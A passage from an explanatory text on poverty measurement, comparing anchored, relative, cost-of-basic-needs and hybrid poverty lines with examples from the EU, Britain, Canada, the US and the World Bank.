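One weakness of an anchored rate is that it depends on the choice of price index. Between 2005 and 2011, the EU's consumer price index rose by 15.4 percent, while the index for consumer spending in the national accounts rose by 8.9 percent. Most of the difference arose outside the euro area. A line frozen in 2005 would be 6 percent higher in 2011 with the first index than with the second. That difference would move a poverty rate of 17 percent by more than 2 points by the rule of thumb above, about as much as the rise in the EU-15 after 2007.

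### The United States, frozen at the end

American researchers have frozen a line at the end of the period instead of the beginning. They used the Supplemental Poverty Measure, whose line follows what families near the middle spend on basics. The measure dates only from 2011, so they had to rebuild it for earlier years. *Waging War on Poverty* reconstructs a moving line for 1967 to 2012 from each period's spending data. A companion study from Columbia University applies the 2012 line to earlier years, adjusting it only for prices.

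Poverty fell by nearly 40 percent between 1967 and 2012 under the anchored version, according to the Columbia School of Social Work. The moving version also shows a better trend than the stagnant official rate, mainly because the Supplemental measure counts benefits such as food assistance as income.

The Center on Poverty and Social Policy (2025), also at Columbia, measured poverty among working-age adults using their incomes before taxes and government benefits. Between 1967 and 2024, poverty by this measure fell on the anchored line but rose on the moving Supplemental line and on a purely relative one. More working-age adults therefore had enough market income to reach a fixed standard of living, but fewer had enough to keep up with a rising one. Government programmes reduced poverty among these adults more over time by every measure.

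The choice of base year also affects the result. In case A of the five-person example, if the line is frozen at its starting value of 6 dollars, the number of poor people falls by half, from two before the boom to one after. If it is frozen at its final value of 12 dollars, the number falls by a third, from three to two. Each frozen line applies one year's standard to both years, and neither is more correct.

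Wimer, Vinh and colleagues compare lines anchored in 2012 and in 2022 with moving and purely relative lines in *2023 Poverty Rates in Historical Perspective*. Using a single base year is risky because any mistake in it affects every other year of the series. In July, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reissued official Supplemental thresholds, including the one for 2022 (Census Bureau, 2026).

### The case for letting the line move

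If poverty in a rich country means exclusion from ordinary life, the poverty line has to move with ordinary living standards. Ireland's government took this view in 1997, when it defined people as poor if they lacked the resources for a standard of living that Irish society generally regards as acceptable. Layte and colleagues defend the relative line on the same grounds, even though they knew well what it had shown during the boom. They argue that if the share of people below the line rises over the medium to long term, many of them may become unable to take a full part in society.

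The relative poverty rate among Irish pensioners showed that pensions were falling behind everyone else's income, which a frozen line would not have shown. The rate fell again to 9.6 percent by 2009, and Social Justice Ireland attributes this mainly to the government raising pensions.

The moving line is easier to defend for comparing 1994 with 2024 than for comparing 2009 with 2012. Atkinson and colleagues remark that nobody would judge living conditions in Europe today by the standards of Renaissance Italy. They add that over the short and medium term a relative rate makes sense only alongside figures for real incomes. Customs and expectations take years to follow incomes, while a line at 60 percent of the median follows them at once. This lag does little harm in a long expansion but matters a great deal in a sudden slump, because the line drops before people's idea of a decent life has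 changed and long before rents and debts have adjusted.

The EU publishes both rates. In 2001 it adopted the relative rate as a primary indicator and an anchored rate as a secondary one. Eurostat uses 2005 or 2008 as the base year for the anchored rate. In 2014 an EU committee added the growth of real household income to the list of indicators. Layte and colleagues would turn the measures into a ranked set of targets. Their first priority is that people on low incomes become better off in real terms, their second is that fewer people lack what society currently regards as necessities, and their third is that the share of people below the relative line falls.

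In Britain, a 2016 Act also requires the government to publish both rates, at least for children: the share in households below 60 percent of the current median income, and the share below 60 percent of the median in a base year, adjusted for prices. The Department for Work and Pensions calls the second rate "absolute low income" and until recently used 2010/11 as the base year.

### Britain moves its base year

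On 26 March 2026 DWP changed the base year to 2024/25 because its income data had improved. People often forget or leave out benefits in interviews, and for the first time DWP had replaced their answers about the main benefits and tax credits with government payment records. Clegg (2026), in *A clearer picture of household incomes*, singled out the use of these records as what made the release significant.

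The records added 2 to 3 percent to the median and considerably more to incomes near the bottom, where people depend most on benefits. The relative poverty rate was therefore 1 to 2 percentage points lower than under the old method, and about 3 points lower for pensioners.

This created a mismatch for the absolute rate, because the old line was 60 percent of a 2010/11 median that DWP had calculated from survey answers alone. Comparing incomes from the improved data with that line would have made people look better off than in 2010/11, partly because the new data included money they had already been receiving but the survey had missed. DWP could not recalculate the old median because its links to the records are good enough only from 2018/19 onwards. It concluded that keeping the old base year would not be "analytically robust", and moved the line to a year with linked data.

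This reason is sound but incomplete. DWP could have kept the old line and raised it by the 2 or 3 percent that the records add to the median today. That would have preserved most of the continuity, but it would have required assuming that people under-reported their benefits to the same extent in 2010/11 as they do now.

In the new base year, the absolute and relative rates are the same because both lines are 60 percent of the 2024/25 median. Both rates were 16 percent before housing costs and 20 percent after. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, announced that 13.4 million people were in absolute poverty, and the same number were in relative poverty. The two rates will differ again once DWP publishes data for another year.

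The change of base raised the absolute rate for earlier years a great deal, because the new line reflects real income growth since 2010/11 as well as the better data. DWP published the old and new after-housing-costs figures side by side for three years.

| | Children, old | Children, new | Pensioners, old | Pensioners, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 19% | 28% | 9% | 16% |
| 2022/23 | 22% | 31% | 8% | 14% |
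| 2023/24 | 23% | 30% | 9% | 15% |

For working-age adults, the new rate is 5 points higher in each year. The benefit records lower the rate, but the later base year raises it by more. DWP cannot say exactly how much each change contributes. It describes the result as a reclassification, not the correction of an error, which is fair because no family became poorer and the old figures were right for the old line.

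The new absolute rate for children in 2024/25 was 27 percent, a statistically insignificant fall of 3 points from the 30 percent in the new series. Compared with the 23 percent published a year earlier, it would look like a rise of 4 points. In the table, the rate for children rose by a point between 2022/23 and 2023/24 in the old series but fell by a point in the new one. Differences that small may be noise, but they show that the choice of base year can affect the direction of a short trend as well as its level.

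DWP tells readers to compare years on either side of the break by adding the change up to 2021/22 in the old data to the change since 2021/22 in the new data. Its example is the number of children in relative poverty after housing costs.

- From 2010/11 to 2021/22, old data: 4,224,793 − 3,597,742 = 627,051
- From 2021/22 to 2024/25, new data: 4,026,597 − 3,950,355 = 76,242
- Total increase: 703,293

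Subtracting the first year's figure from the last gives an increase of 428,855, which leaves out the 274,438 children who were counted as above the line in 2021/22 because of the benefit records.

This works reasonably well for relative poverty, because the line is defined the same way before and after the break. The sum is harder to interpret for absolute poverty, because it would add people who crossed a line based on 2010/11 to people who crossed a higher one based on 2024/25. The total would not measure movement across a single standard of living.

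DWP had planned to extend the linked data back to 2018/19 on 30 June 2026, but found a problem in its final checks. Its *Households Below Average Income (HBAI) statistics* now gives March 2027 as the date. Measuring the change in absolute child poverty since 2010/11 requires using two series, which differ by 8 or 9 percentage points in each of the three years for which DWP has published both.

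## Lines built from the cost of basic needs

The British government can set a poverty line at 60 percent of median income without knowing what that sum will buy. Many developing countries instead set the line by pricing a list of basic needs. Their statisticians usually update the prices every year but the list only every several years, so the line's real value changes only when they revise the list.

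### From calories to a poverty line

Ravallion calls this the cost-of-basic-needs method and names Seebohm Rowntree's 1899 study of York as the pioneering example. Statisticians usually start with food, because nutritionists can estimate how much energy people need. A common figure is 2,100 calories per person a day, averaged over adults and children. Many different diets would supply that, so statisticians pick one that resembles what people near the poverty line eat.

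This is a little circular, since statisticians don't yet know where the line is. Ravallion's solution is to guess and check. Statisticians might calculate a line from the diet of the third-poorest tenth of the population. If between 20 and 30 percent of people fall below that line, the guess was right. If not, they try other groups until the line falls within the group they used to calculate it.

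Suppose the people in this group eat food that supplies 1,680 calories a day and costs $1.60. They would need a quarter more of each food to reach 2,100 calories, and the cost of that larger amount, $2.00 a day, is the food poverty line.

The allowance for non-food needs is harder to set, and Ravallion thinks it is probably the most contentious number in poverty measurement. Orshansky used the average American family's food share to convert a food budget into a total poverty line. Ravallion instead derives two poverty lines from how people near the food line spend their money.

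- **The lower line.** Some people spend $2.00 a day in total, so they could just afford the diet if they bought nothing else. Suppose that they spend $1.40 on food and $0.60 on other things. They are going short of food to buy those things, which suggests that the things are essential. The lower line is $2.00 + $0.60 = $2.60.
- **The upper line.** Other people spend $2.00 a day on food alone. If their total spending is typically $3.20, the upper line is $3.20.

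In symbols, let b be the food line and f(y) the typical food spending of people whose total spending is y. Then

lower line = b + (b − f(b))

upper line = the y for which f(y) = b

The upper line is a ceiling only if people meet their needs in a certain order. Ravallion assumes that once they have enough food to survive, they secure basic non-food goods, such as a home and clothes fit for work or school, before they buy the rest of an adequate diet. If so, anyone who spends $2.00 on food already has those goods. The assumption is plausible, and it would explain why underfed people spend money on things other than food.

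In this example the upper line is 23 percent above the lower one, although both include the cost of the same diet. Both lines measure what people can afford rather than what they eat, so this method does not count someone with $3.20 a day as poor, even if they eat badly.

Statisticians can update the line by adjusting it with a price index, preferably one weighted to poor people's spending, or by repeating the whole calculation. Repeating the calculation works better when surveys change. If a new questionnaire records more non-food spending, the recalculated upper line rises too, much as Burkina Faso's line did. The people below it are still those who spend less than $2.00 on food, so the new survey alone does not change the poverty rate. Ravallion credits this result to Lanjouw and Lanjouw, and notes that it holds only if tastes and relative prices stay the same.

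### Why richer regions can get higher lines

The food-energy-intake method is a shortcut that needs no price data. Statisticians plot people's calorie intake against their total spending and set the poverty line at the spending level where people typically reach 2,100 calories a day. Because the method uses total spending, the line already includes non-food spending.

Doing this separately for each region causes a problem. In a country where prices are the same everywhere, villagers might typically reach 2,100 calories when they spend $2.60 a day. City dwellers eat more meat and less cassava, eat out more often and do less physical work, so they might typically reach 2,100 calories only when they spend $3.60. The method would then set the city's line $1.00 higher, even though $2.60 buys the same things in both places.

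A villager who spends $2.80 a day does not count as poor. If she moves to the city and spends $3.30, she counts as poor even though she can buy more of everything. If enough people do the same, measured poverty rises while all of them become better off.

Defenders of the food-energy method argue that it respects differences in taste. Ravallion replies that choosing to buy fewer and more expensive calories does not make people poorer. The food-energy and cost-of-basic-needs methods can give very different results. In Indonesia, he and Bidani found virtually no correlation between the regional poverty rankings from the two methods. In urban Bangladesh, the food-energy line fell between 1985 and 1988 although prices generally rose.

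These problems also matter for the World Bank's line, which is based on national lines. Allen (2017), in *Absolute Poverty*, describes the food-energy calculation as the usual procedure behind the 74 national lines that the Bank's researchers had collected by 2009. He also cites Atkinson's finding that calorie requirements in ten poor countries ranged from 2,030 to 3,000 per adult.

### The cheapest adequate diet

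Allen, an economic historian, wanted a line that meant the same thing everywhere. He dropped the observed diet and asked a computer to find the cheapest combination of foods that meets a set of nutritional requirements. For food i, let p be the price, F the quantity and n_j the amount of nutrient j in each unit. R_j is the amount of that nutrient a person needs. The problem is to

minimise Σ p_i F_i, subject to Σ n_ji F_i ≥ R_j for every nutrient j, and F_i ≥ 0

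Finding the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements is a linear programme, because a diet's cost and nutrient content are simple sums over its foods. The economist George Stigler posed the problem in 1945, and his answer for the United States in 1939 was a yearly diet of 168 kilograms of wheat flour, 129 of dried beans, 50 of cabbage, 23 of evaporated milk and 10 of spinach. Stigler thought it absurd to recommend this diet to anyone.

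The solution never contains more foods than there are requirements. If calories are the only requirement, the solution is the single food that supplies them most cheaply. Allen tried four sets of requirements with 2011 prices from 20 countries.

| Requirements | Average number of foods | Average weight per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 calories a day | 1 | 131 kg |
| 2,100 calories, protein and fat | 2.4 | 200 kg |
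| The same, plus iron, folate, thiamine, niacin and vitamins B12 and C | 5 | 344 kg |
| The same, plus six more vitamins and minerals | 6.4 | 426 kg |

In eight countries the first diet is entirely vegetable oil, about a cup a day, and nobody could survive on it. The second would cause widespread scurvy because it has almost no vitamin C. On the fourth, a Chinese person would have to eat 763 kilograms of food a year. Allen chose the third, in which a cheap grain supplies most of the calories and the rest comes from a little oil, some fish or milk, and a vegetable.

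Ravallion warned in 1998 that the cheapest diet may be so unlike what people eat that a poverty line based on it is of doubtful use for policy. Allen tested this by comparing the third diet with average food consumption in 1961, when many people in developing countries were poor. In 11 developing countries, people ate only 14 percent more by weight than the model predicted, and the broad mix of foods was similar. In the richest countries, they ate almost three times as much. Allen concludes that poor people's diets follow necessity fairly closely, though the model wrongly predicted that sorghum and millet would be the main grains in China and India.

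Allen cites an estimate that Indian migrants' preference for the food they grew up with raises the cost of their calories by about 5 percent, which would add some 3 percent to the poverty line. He leaves this out because he sees no reason to allow Indians a more expensive standard than people in Niger just for preferring rice.

The nutrient requirements are less scientific than they look. Seven milligrams of niacin a day is roughly enough to prevent pellagra, a deficiency disease, but the World Health Organization recommends 21 for adult men. About 90 percent of Indians are anaemic by current standards, so an adequate iron intake does not separate the poor from everyone else. Allen says poor people have a voice in his line because he chose the requirements that best matched what people ate. But if they had eaten worse, lower requirements might have been the best match.

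### Needs-based counts of the world's poor

Allen added housing (three square metres per person), fuel, light, clothing and soap to the diet. He left out schooling and medical care. The amounts of fuel and clothing vary with the climate, and he estimated by how much from old surveys of workers in St Petersburg and Bombay. Low-paid workers in St Petersburg had used the equivalent of 53 metres of cotton cloth per head for clothes, shoes and bedding, compared with 19 metres for those in Bombay.

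In developing countries, the resulting line was on average about 40 percent above the World Bank's line of $1.90 a day. It implied 50 percent more poor people in the 17 countries for which he had estimates. The number of poor people changed little in sub-Saharan Africa, but it rose by 20 percent in India and 74 percent in China, and roughly tripled in Indonesia, Vietnam and Sri Lanka. In Indonesia the poverty rate rose from 14 to 46 percent.

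A line based on the second diet, the one that causes scurvy, averaged $1.84 in developing countries, very close to the Bank's $1.90.

The Bank has since raised its line to $3 a day. Allen's average is roughly $2.66 a day in 2011 prices, or about $3.20 in 2021 prices after adjusting for US inflation. The comparison is loose because the price data have also changed, but it suggests that the new line is near Allen's average. His larger disagreement was about differences between countries, which a single line cannot reflect. His line was below $1.90 in several African countries and almost twice that in some South Asian ones.

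Allen's line was also almost twice as high in rich countries, mainly because of rent. In New York, renting three square metres cost $1.76 a day, which would leave 14 cents out of $1.90 for food and everything else. Allen put the American line at $3.72 and found 4.6 million people below it, or 1.5 percent of the population. The share was 1.25 percent in Britain and 0.63 percent in France. These figures are uncertain because they use big-city rents and surveys measure the lowest incomes badly. Without rent, the number of Americans below the line falls to 3.6 million.

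Moatsos, the critic of the World Bank's method, has made global estimates in a similar way. He prices a basic basket in each country's own currency every year, so he does not need purchasing power parities. In The India Forum he points out that the national lines behind the $3 figure vary widely, with a standard deviation of more than half their mean. The Bank objects that telling countries what poverty is would be paternalistic. He answers that the Bank could offer them several versions of a needs-based line to choose from.

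The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has built lines of this kind for the EU in a project called ABSPO, short for "measuring and monitoring absolute poverty". Its researchers construct each member state's line from the cost of food. Moatsos replaced these national lines with a single European one. Besides its effects in Finland and Romania, the change cut measured poverty in Belgium by 53 percent, and only three countries kept their place in the ranking.

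Another objection to Allen's line is that it covers little beyond physical needs. Ravallion (2019) argues in *On Measuring Global Poverty* that absolute measures ignore social effects on welfare. For example, the line's allowance of three square metres of housing and a change of clothes would not be enough to make someone presentable at a job interview in Paris. As a country grows richer, the line rises only if the prices of the same few goods rise, so its income elasticity is close to 0. This makes it useful for counting people who cannot meet their physical needs, but of little use for measuring poverty in rich countries.

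### Rowntree's lists and the Minimum Income Standard

Rowntree's first York budget was nearly as bare as Allen's. It covered food, rent, clothing, fuel and a few household sundries, and he pointed out that a family living on it could never take a bus or buy a newspaper. When he surveyed the city again in 1936, he updated the prices and also expanded his list of what a family needed, adding a newspaper, a radio, stamps and a trade union subscription.

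In Britain today, members of the public write such lists. Since 2008, researchers at Loughborough University have brought together small groups to agree what a household needs to live with dignity and take part in society. Each group discusses the budget for people like its own members, such as parents or pensioners. Members consider an imaginary household rather than their own, and go through its home room by room. A nutritionist checks the menus, and other experts calculate how much fuel the household needs. The researchers then price everything, including small items such as nail clippers.

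The result is the Minimum Income Standard. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026) describes its four-year cycle. Groups drew up the lists from scratch in 2024. In 2025 the researchers changed little except the prices, according to the Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2025* (2025). New groups reviewed the lists in 2026, only prices will change in 2027, and the cycle starts again in 2028. During a review, an item changes only if the group has a clear reason and everyone agrees, so by default the standard keeps its real value.

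In the 2026 review, the groups decided that every household's budget should cover a private rent. Earlier groups had assumed that pensioners and families with children would rent from a council or housing association. The new groups still thought such a home was good enough, but no longer believed that a household could get one within a reasonable time. One father in Cardiff reported an estimated wait of at least eight years, even though his son is disabled. The change raised the rent in the budget by 50 percent for families with children and 34 percent for pensioner couples.

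For a lone parent with two children, the earnings needed to reach the standard rose from £60,800 a year to £67,600. Under the old housing assumption, they would have fallen to £59,800, mainly because the government had extended free childcare. The change in the housing assumption therefore accounts for more than the whole increase.

Some of the smaller changes raised the budgets and others lowered them. Pensioners' budgets gained £200 a year per person for health care, such as physiotherapy while they wait for a public appointment, and more money for hairdressing. The budget for working-age adults without children regained a £5.99 streaming subscription that an earlier list had dropped. Carpets came off the list because private landlords normally provide flooring, and the fuel allowance fell because newer boilers use less gas. Consumer prices rose by 2.8 percent over the year. The pensioner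 couple's budget rose by 4.9 percent without rent and 12.3 percent with it, while the budget for a couple with two children rose by 2.1 percent without rent and childcare and 5.1 percent with them.

The housing change fits Sen's distinction between goods and what they enable people to do, because tenants still need a safe, warm home but can no longer get one cheaply. A poverty line tied to median income would not rise with this cost unless median income also rose.

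That may help to explain why the share of people below the standard has risen while relative poverty has shown no such increase. The share rose from 27.2 percent in 2008/09 to 37.5 percent in 2023/24, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Households living below a Minimum Income Standard*, and more than half of all children are now below the standard. The Foundation attributes the difference to a relative line being less sensitive to rising costs. This is reasonable, but the 37.5 percent combines the effects of prices, incomes and the groups' decisions, and separating them would require a count using the 2008 list.

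The 2026 switch to private renting should not make that share jump. The researchers compare what households have left after paying their actual rent with a budget that excludes rent, so assuming a higher rent does not affect the comparison. They also phase in changes to the list by averaging several years' budgets.

The Foundation does not call the standard a poverty line, because the groups discuss what is acceptable, not who is poor. A single adult needs to earn £31,500 a year to reach it, well above the £24,853 that full-time work at the minimum wage pays. Almost everyone below 60 percent of median income is also below the standard, but many people below the standard are not poor by the official measure.

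### Canada's Market Basket Measure

Canada's official poverty line is the Market Basket Measure, the cost of a basket of food, clothing, shelter, transport and other expenses. The government adopted it in 2018, and the law requires regular reviews. The basket is meant to represent a "modest, basic standard of living" for a couple with a girl of 9 and a boy of 13. Statistics Canada prices it separately for each region and adjusts the total for families of other sizes.

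Reviews of the Market Basket Measure ran from 2008 to 2010, from 2018 to 2020 and from 2023 to 2025, according to Statistics Canada. In the agency's *The proposed methodology for the 2023-base Market Basket Measure of poverty* (2025), the new basket costs about 2 percent more than the old one on average, and the poverty rate for 2023 rises from 10.2 to 10.9 percent. The number of poor people grows by 269,000, or almost 7 percent, because many families live just above the line. The previous review had a larger effect, raising the rate for 2018 by 2.3 percentage points. The agency expects smaller jumps from now on because it will review the basket every five years.

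Changes in some regions were much larger than the average. The line rose by 10.5 percent in Hamilton, Ontario, and fell by 7.7 percent in rural Alberta. The poverty rate rose by 1.2 percentage points in Ontario and fell by 1.4 points in Nova Scotia.

Very little of this increase came from new ideas about what people need. The main addition was a separate allowance for telephone and internet service, based on a minimum standard from the telecommunications regulator. The clothing list dates from 2012, because nobody in Canada has published a newer one. In Hamilton, almost all of the increase came from shelter, which rose 30 percent when the statisticians replaced 2016 census data with 2021 data and adjusted their model.

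Part of that jump probably reflects several years of rising rents that the annual updates had missed, since a review corrects old prices as well as the list of items in the basket. Between reviews, Statistics Canada raises the shelter allowance by the province's general price index rather than a rent index. It tested several rent indexes and found that two fluctuated too much and others ran too high or too low. The general index was closest to the census on average, but it can still be far off in a city where rents have risen sharply.

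Participants in the consultations complained that the rent allowance was still too low, since nobody could find a flat for that amount. Statistics Canada agreed that asking rents are higher, but replied that most poor people are not looking for a flat. More than a third of tenants have not moved for five years, and they usually pay less. Counting only tenants who moved within the last five years would have raised the shelter allowance in Toronto by 21 percent, and the whole poverty line there by nearly 9 percent.

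The British groups asked whether a household could find such a home today, while the Canadian statisticians asked what tenants pay on average. The Canadian approach is better for counting the poor, because a line based on a higher rent than sitting tenants pay would count too many of them as poor. The British figure is more realistic for a family that has to move.

### A line that moves in steps

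Between reviews, a needs-based line behaves like a fixed one. At each review, several years of accumulated changes take effect at once, and the headline poverty rate for that year would jump unless statisticians adjusted for it.

Statistics Canada recalculated poverty rates back to 2020 with the new basket. Its *Dimensions of Poverty Hub update, 2023-base Market Basket Measure* (2025) shows almost the same trend with both baskets: the rate rose from 6.8 percent in 2020 to 10.9 percent in 2023 with the new one, and from 6.4 to 10.2 percent with the old one. For longer periods, the agency offers an index of changes since 2015 that spans the different baskets. Like the sum that DWP recommends for British child poverty, the index combines changes measured against different lines. Later releases omit the old basket. *Canadian Income Survey, 2024* (2026) reports a rate of 11.0 percent for 2024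 and now gives 11.1 percent for 2023, up from the earlier 10.9. The agency had announced that this release would use new population estimates, which may explain the difference.

How far the line moves at a review depends partly on whose spending the statisticians look at. Canada takes its rents and several other costs from families in the second-poorest tenth. If those families become better off and rent better homes, the next basket will cost more, even if the official standard of housing stays the same. This adds a relative element that isn't obvious from the list. Statistics Canada plans to study whether to keep using this group. Ravallion's procedure limits the problem, because when fewer people are poor, statisticians have to look at what a poorer group buys.

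### Who writes the list

Allen wrote his own list. The British list comes from groups of seven to nine people. Officials put together the Canadian one by combining other bodies' standards and consulting experts, charities and the public. The food in the Canadian basket follows the health ministry's guidelines, and the number of bedrooms follows the national housing agency's standard. A food charity and a social planning council in Winnipeg drew up the clothing list with help from people on low and modest incomes.

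The evidence is strongest for food, though even there someone has to choose whether the standard is preventing disease or good health. Surveys show what poor people buy, but not whether it is enough. Group discussion can settle what a society finds acceptable, but another group might decide differently, as happened with the streaming subscription. The British researchers reduce this risk by asking further groups about disputed items.

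Needs-based lines still depend on judgement. Researchers in Norway, for example, have used two budgets, one for an "acceptable" standard of living and a stricter "minimum" budget, which one researcher derived from the first. The Nordic Welfare Centre reports that in 2019–2021, 10.3 percent of households fell below the acceptable budget and 4.6 percent below the minimum. Using the acceptable budget instead of the minimum therefore more than doubles the number of households counted as poor.

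The Centre also cites the Finnish researcher Mäkinen, who regards such budgets as relative measures because they depend on what a society finds acceptable. Their contents are relative in this sense, but the budgets do not have to follow median income, as the British housing decision showed. If nobody revises them, they do not have to follow any other standard either, and the Norwegian minimum budget has not been revised since 2016.

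## Lines that combine a fixed floor with a moving part

A basic-needs line rises in real terms only when someone revises the list of needs. A hybrid line moves by formula every year, though less than a relative line does. Economists designed it for the common case where the incomes of the poor grow, but more slowly than the median. Fewer people then fall below a fixed line while more fall below a relative one, as happened in Ireland during its boom.

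Decerf (2020), in *Combining absolute and relative poverty*, argues that publishing both rates is not enough, because a policymaker who wants to reduce both kinds of poverty can draw no conclusion when the rates move in opposite directions. That overstates the problem a little, since each of the two Irish rates was informative. But a government that has to rank two policies needs a single measure, and to build one it must decide how much a gain in purchasing power makes up for falling further behind the rest of society.

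### Ways to mix two lines

James Foster's proposal of 1998 was a weighted geometric mean. With z_a for the fixed line, z_r for the relative line and ρ for a weight between 0 and 1,

z = z_a^(1−ρ) × z_r^ρ

If the fixed line is 3 dollars, the relative line is 6 dollars and the weights are equal, the combined line is their geometric mean, √18, or about 4.24 dollars. Because the relative line z_r is proportional to median income, its weight ρ is also the combined line's income elasticity. With ρ at 0.5, the combined line doubles when the median quadruples.

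A constant elasticity fits national poverty lines badly because their elasticity rises with income. Foster's line also has no floor. In a country with a median of 2 dollars, 60 percent of the median is 1.20 dollars, and Foster's line would be 1.90 dollars, below the fixed line of 3 dollars.

In 2001 Anthony Atkinson and François Bourguignon proposed using whichever line is higher:

z = max(z_a, kM)

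Here M is mean consumption per person. They considered two needs, physical survival and social inclusion, and assumed that survival costs the same everywhere while the cost of inclusion is proportional to M. A person escapes poverty only by meeting both needs. They chose k = 0.37 after examining 33 national lines and set z_a at the World Bank's dollar a day, according to Jolliffe and Prydz. The line stays at 1 dollar until mean consumption reaches 2.70 dollars and then rises in proportion to it.

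From that point on the line has an elasticity of 1, so growth that raises all incomes in the same proportion does nothing to reduce poverty. Ravallion and Chen found this very hard to accept for a country like China, and "not least, we would conjecture, in China". They also doubted that the cost of social inclusion shrinks to nothing among very poor people, so they added a constant, a:

z = max(z_a, a + kM)

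They call such a line "weakly relative" because it rises with M, but less than proportionally. By this standard, half of the developing world's population was poor in 2005, and only half of those people were also below the fixed line. The number below the fixed line had fallen since 1981, but the total number of poor people had risen.

Ravallion and Chen first set k at about a third and raised it to a half in 2013. Jolliffe and Prydz then fitted the same kind of formula to 699 national lines from 107 countries and used the median instead of the mean. The World Bank adopted their line in 2018 and updated it in 2022.

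| Proposal | Prices of | Line (dollars a day) | Starts to rise when M reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson and Bourguignon, 2001 | 1985 | max(1.00, 0.37 × mean) | 2.70 |
| Ravallion and Chen, 2011 | 2005 | max(1.25, 0.60 + 0.33 × mean) | About 2.00 |
| Ravallion and Chen, 2013 | 2005 | max(1.25, 0.625 + 0.5 × mean) | 1.25 |
| Jolliffe and Prydz, 2017 | 2011 | max(1.90, 1.00 + 0.5 × median) | 1.80 |
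| World Bank, 2022 | 2017 | max(2.15, 1.15 + 0.5 × median) | 2.00 |

Jolliffe and Prydz preferred a version without the 1.90-dollar floor, but the Bank chose the version with it. Without the floor, a country with a median of 1 dollar would have a line of 1.50 dollars, and people there living on between 1.50 and 1.90 dollars would count as extremely poor but fall above their country's poverty line.

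They also considered a proposal by Gentilini and Sumner (2012), which adds up the people each country counts as poor by its own line and so needs no formula. But countries with similar incomes set very different lines, and some rich countries set lower lines than poorer ones do. A person could therefore stop being counted as poor by moving to a richer country, without consuming more. A line fitted to all the countries together averages out these differences.

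### The societal poverty line

Atkinson's commission also recommended that the World Bank add a measure that reflects each society's own standards. The Bank calls the result the societal poverty line. In 2017 prices it is

z = max(2.15, 1.15 + 0.5 × median)

At a median of 2 dollars, both parts of the formula give 2.15 dollars, and the line starts to rise above that median. At a median of 10 dollars, the line is 6.15 dollars, of which 5 dollars move with the median, so the elasticity is 5 ÷ 6.15, or about 0.81. At a median of 30 dollars, the elasticity is 0.93, so in a rich country the societal line behaves almost like a relative line.

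In 2019, 28 percent of the world's people were below the societal line and 9 percent were below the extreme poverty line of 2.15 dollars a day, according to the World Bank's *Societal poverty measures in the Poverty and Inequality Platform (PIP)*. Since 1990, the societal rate had fallen by about 20 percentage points and the extreme rate by about 30, so the share of people between the two lines had roughly doubled, from 9 to 19 percent.

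Extreme and societal poverty rates are almost the same in low-income countries, where the societal line is at or just above the floor. The rates diverge as countries get richer. Upper-middle-income countries have reduced extreme poverty more than lower-middle-income countries have, but in recent years their societal poverty rates have been just as high. High-income countries have had almost no extreme poverty for three decades, but their societal poverty rates have stayed well above zero.

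In June 2025 the World Bank (2025) still listed societal poverty among its indicators, and its published series now runs to 2025. The floor is by definition the extreme poverty line, so it rose when the Bank raised that line to 3.00 dollars in 2021 prices. The Bank re-estimates the constant separately. If the constant rose only with US prices, from 1.15 to about 1.28 dollars, the line would start to move once the median reached about 3.45 dollars. Under the old formula, converted to the same prices, it started to move at about 2.20 dollars. Because the floor would have risen so much more than the constant, more poor countries would have a line that doesn't respond to growth.

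The 2019 rates of 28 and 9 percent predate this change. The World Bank's newest extreme poverty rate, 10.1 percent for 2024, uses the higher line of 3 dollars, so it is not comparable with either.

### Five people under three hybrid lines

The table shows three hybrid lines for the earlier example of five people in a boom and a slump. Foster's line and the "whichever is higher" line both combine a fixed line of 3 dollars with 60 percent of the median.

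| | Start | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| **Foster's line, equal weights** | 4.24 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| Number below it | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Poverty gap | 11.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| **Whichever is higher** | 6.00 | 12.00 | 3.00 |
| Number below it | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Poverty gap | 20.0% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| **Societal line (2017 form)** | 6.15 | 11.15 | 3.65 |
| Number below it | 2 | 2 | 1 |
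| Poverty gap | 20.5% | 18.5% | 9.0% |

Ravallion and Chen's weak relativity axiom requires that measured poverty fall when all incomes rise in the same proportion, and rise when they all fall in the same proportion. In the boom, Foster's line meets this requirement easily, and the "whichever is higher" line fails it. The societal line barely meets it, because both poor people stay poor but the poverty gap shrinks by 2 points.

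A little algebra shows why. If growth multiplies every income by g, a person who started with income y is still poor afterwards if gy < a + kgM. Dividing by g gives

y < a/g + kM

Growth shrinks the constant a relative to the median, while kM stays the same share of it. If the median starts at 10 dollars, growth can lift people out of societal poverty only if they started between 5.00 and 6.15 dollars. Anyone below half the median remains poor however rich the country becomes. This fits Ravallion and Chen's finding that relative poverty responded less and less to further growth as growth continued.

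The elasticity of Foster's line, by contrast, stays at ρ, so the line keeps falling relative to incomes as they grow. Person 1 would escape poverty once all incomes had risen to 4.5 times their starting level. Both lines satisfy the axiom, but sustained growth can end poverty under Foster's line and not under the societal one.

### When a gain counts as a loss

Suppose the median rises from 10 to 11 dollars, while person 2's income rises from 4.00 to 4.20. The societal line rises to 6.65 dollars, and person 2's shortfall grows from 35 to 37 percent of the line. Person 2 counts as poorer even though they can buy 5 percent more. To keep the shortfall from growing as a share of the line, person 2's income would have had to rise by about 8 percent, or 0.81 times the median's growth.

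A hybrid line therefore changes how fast poor people's incomes have to grow for the measure to record an improvement, but the conflict between fixed and relative lines remains.

Ireland is a hard case for hybrid lines. Between 1994 and 2001, the main unemployment payment rose by a little over 20 percent in real terms, while median income rose by about 61 percent. Any line with a constant elasticity above roughly 0.4 would have risen faster than the payment. Even Foster's line with equal weights would have risen by 27 percent. So most hybrid lines would have shown people living on that payment as worse off, just as the relative line did.

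Whether that is a mistake depends on how much other people's incomes affect a person's welfare and the cost of taking part in society. The line is correct when its elasticity matches the true weight of these effects. Its designers therefore need to know that weight, and national poverty lines are poor evidence of it.

### When the line falls

In the slump, all three lines drop and the number of poor people falls from two to one, although neither of the two poorest people has gained any income. The weak relativity axiom allows this result because it applies only when all incomes change in the same proportion. If every income had halved, the societal poverty gap would have risen from 20.5 to 23.6 percent.

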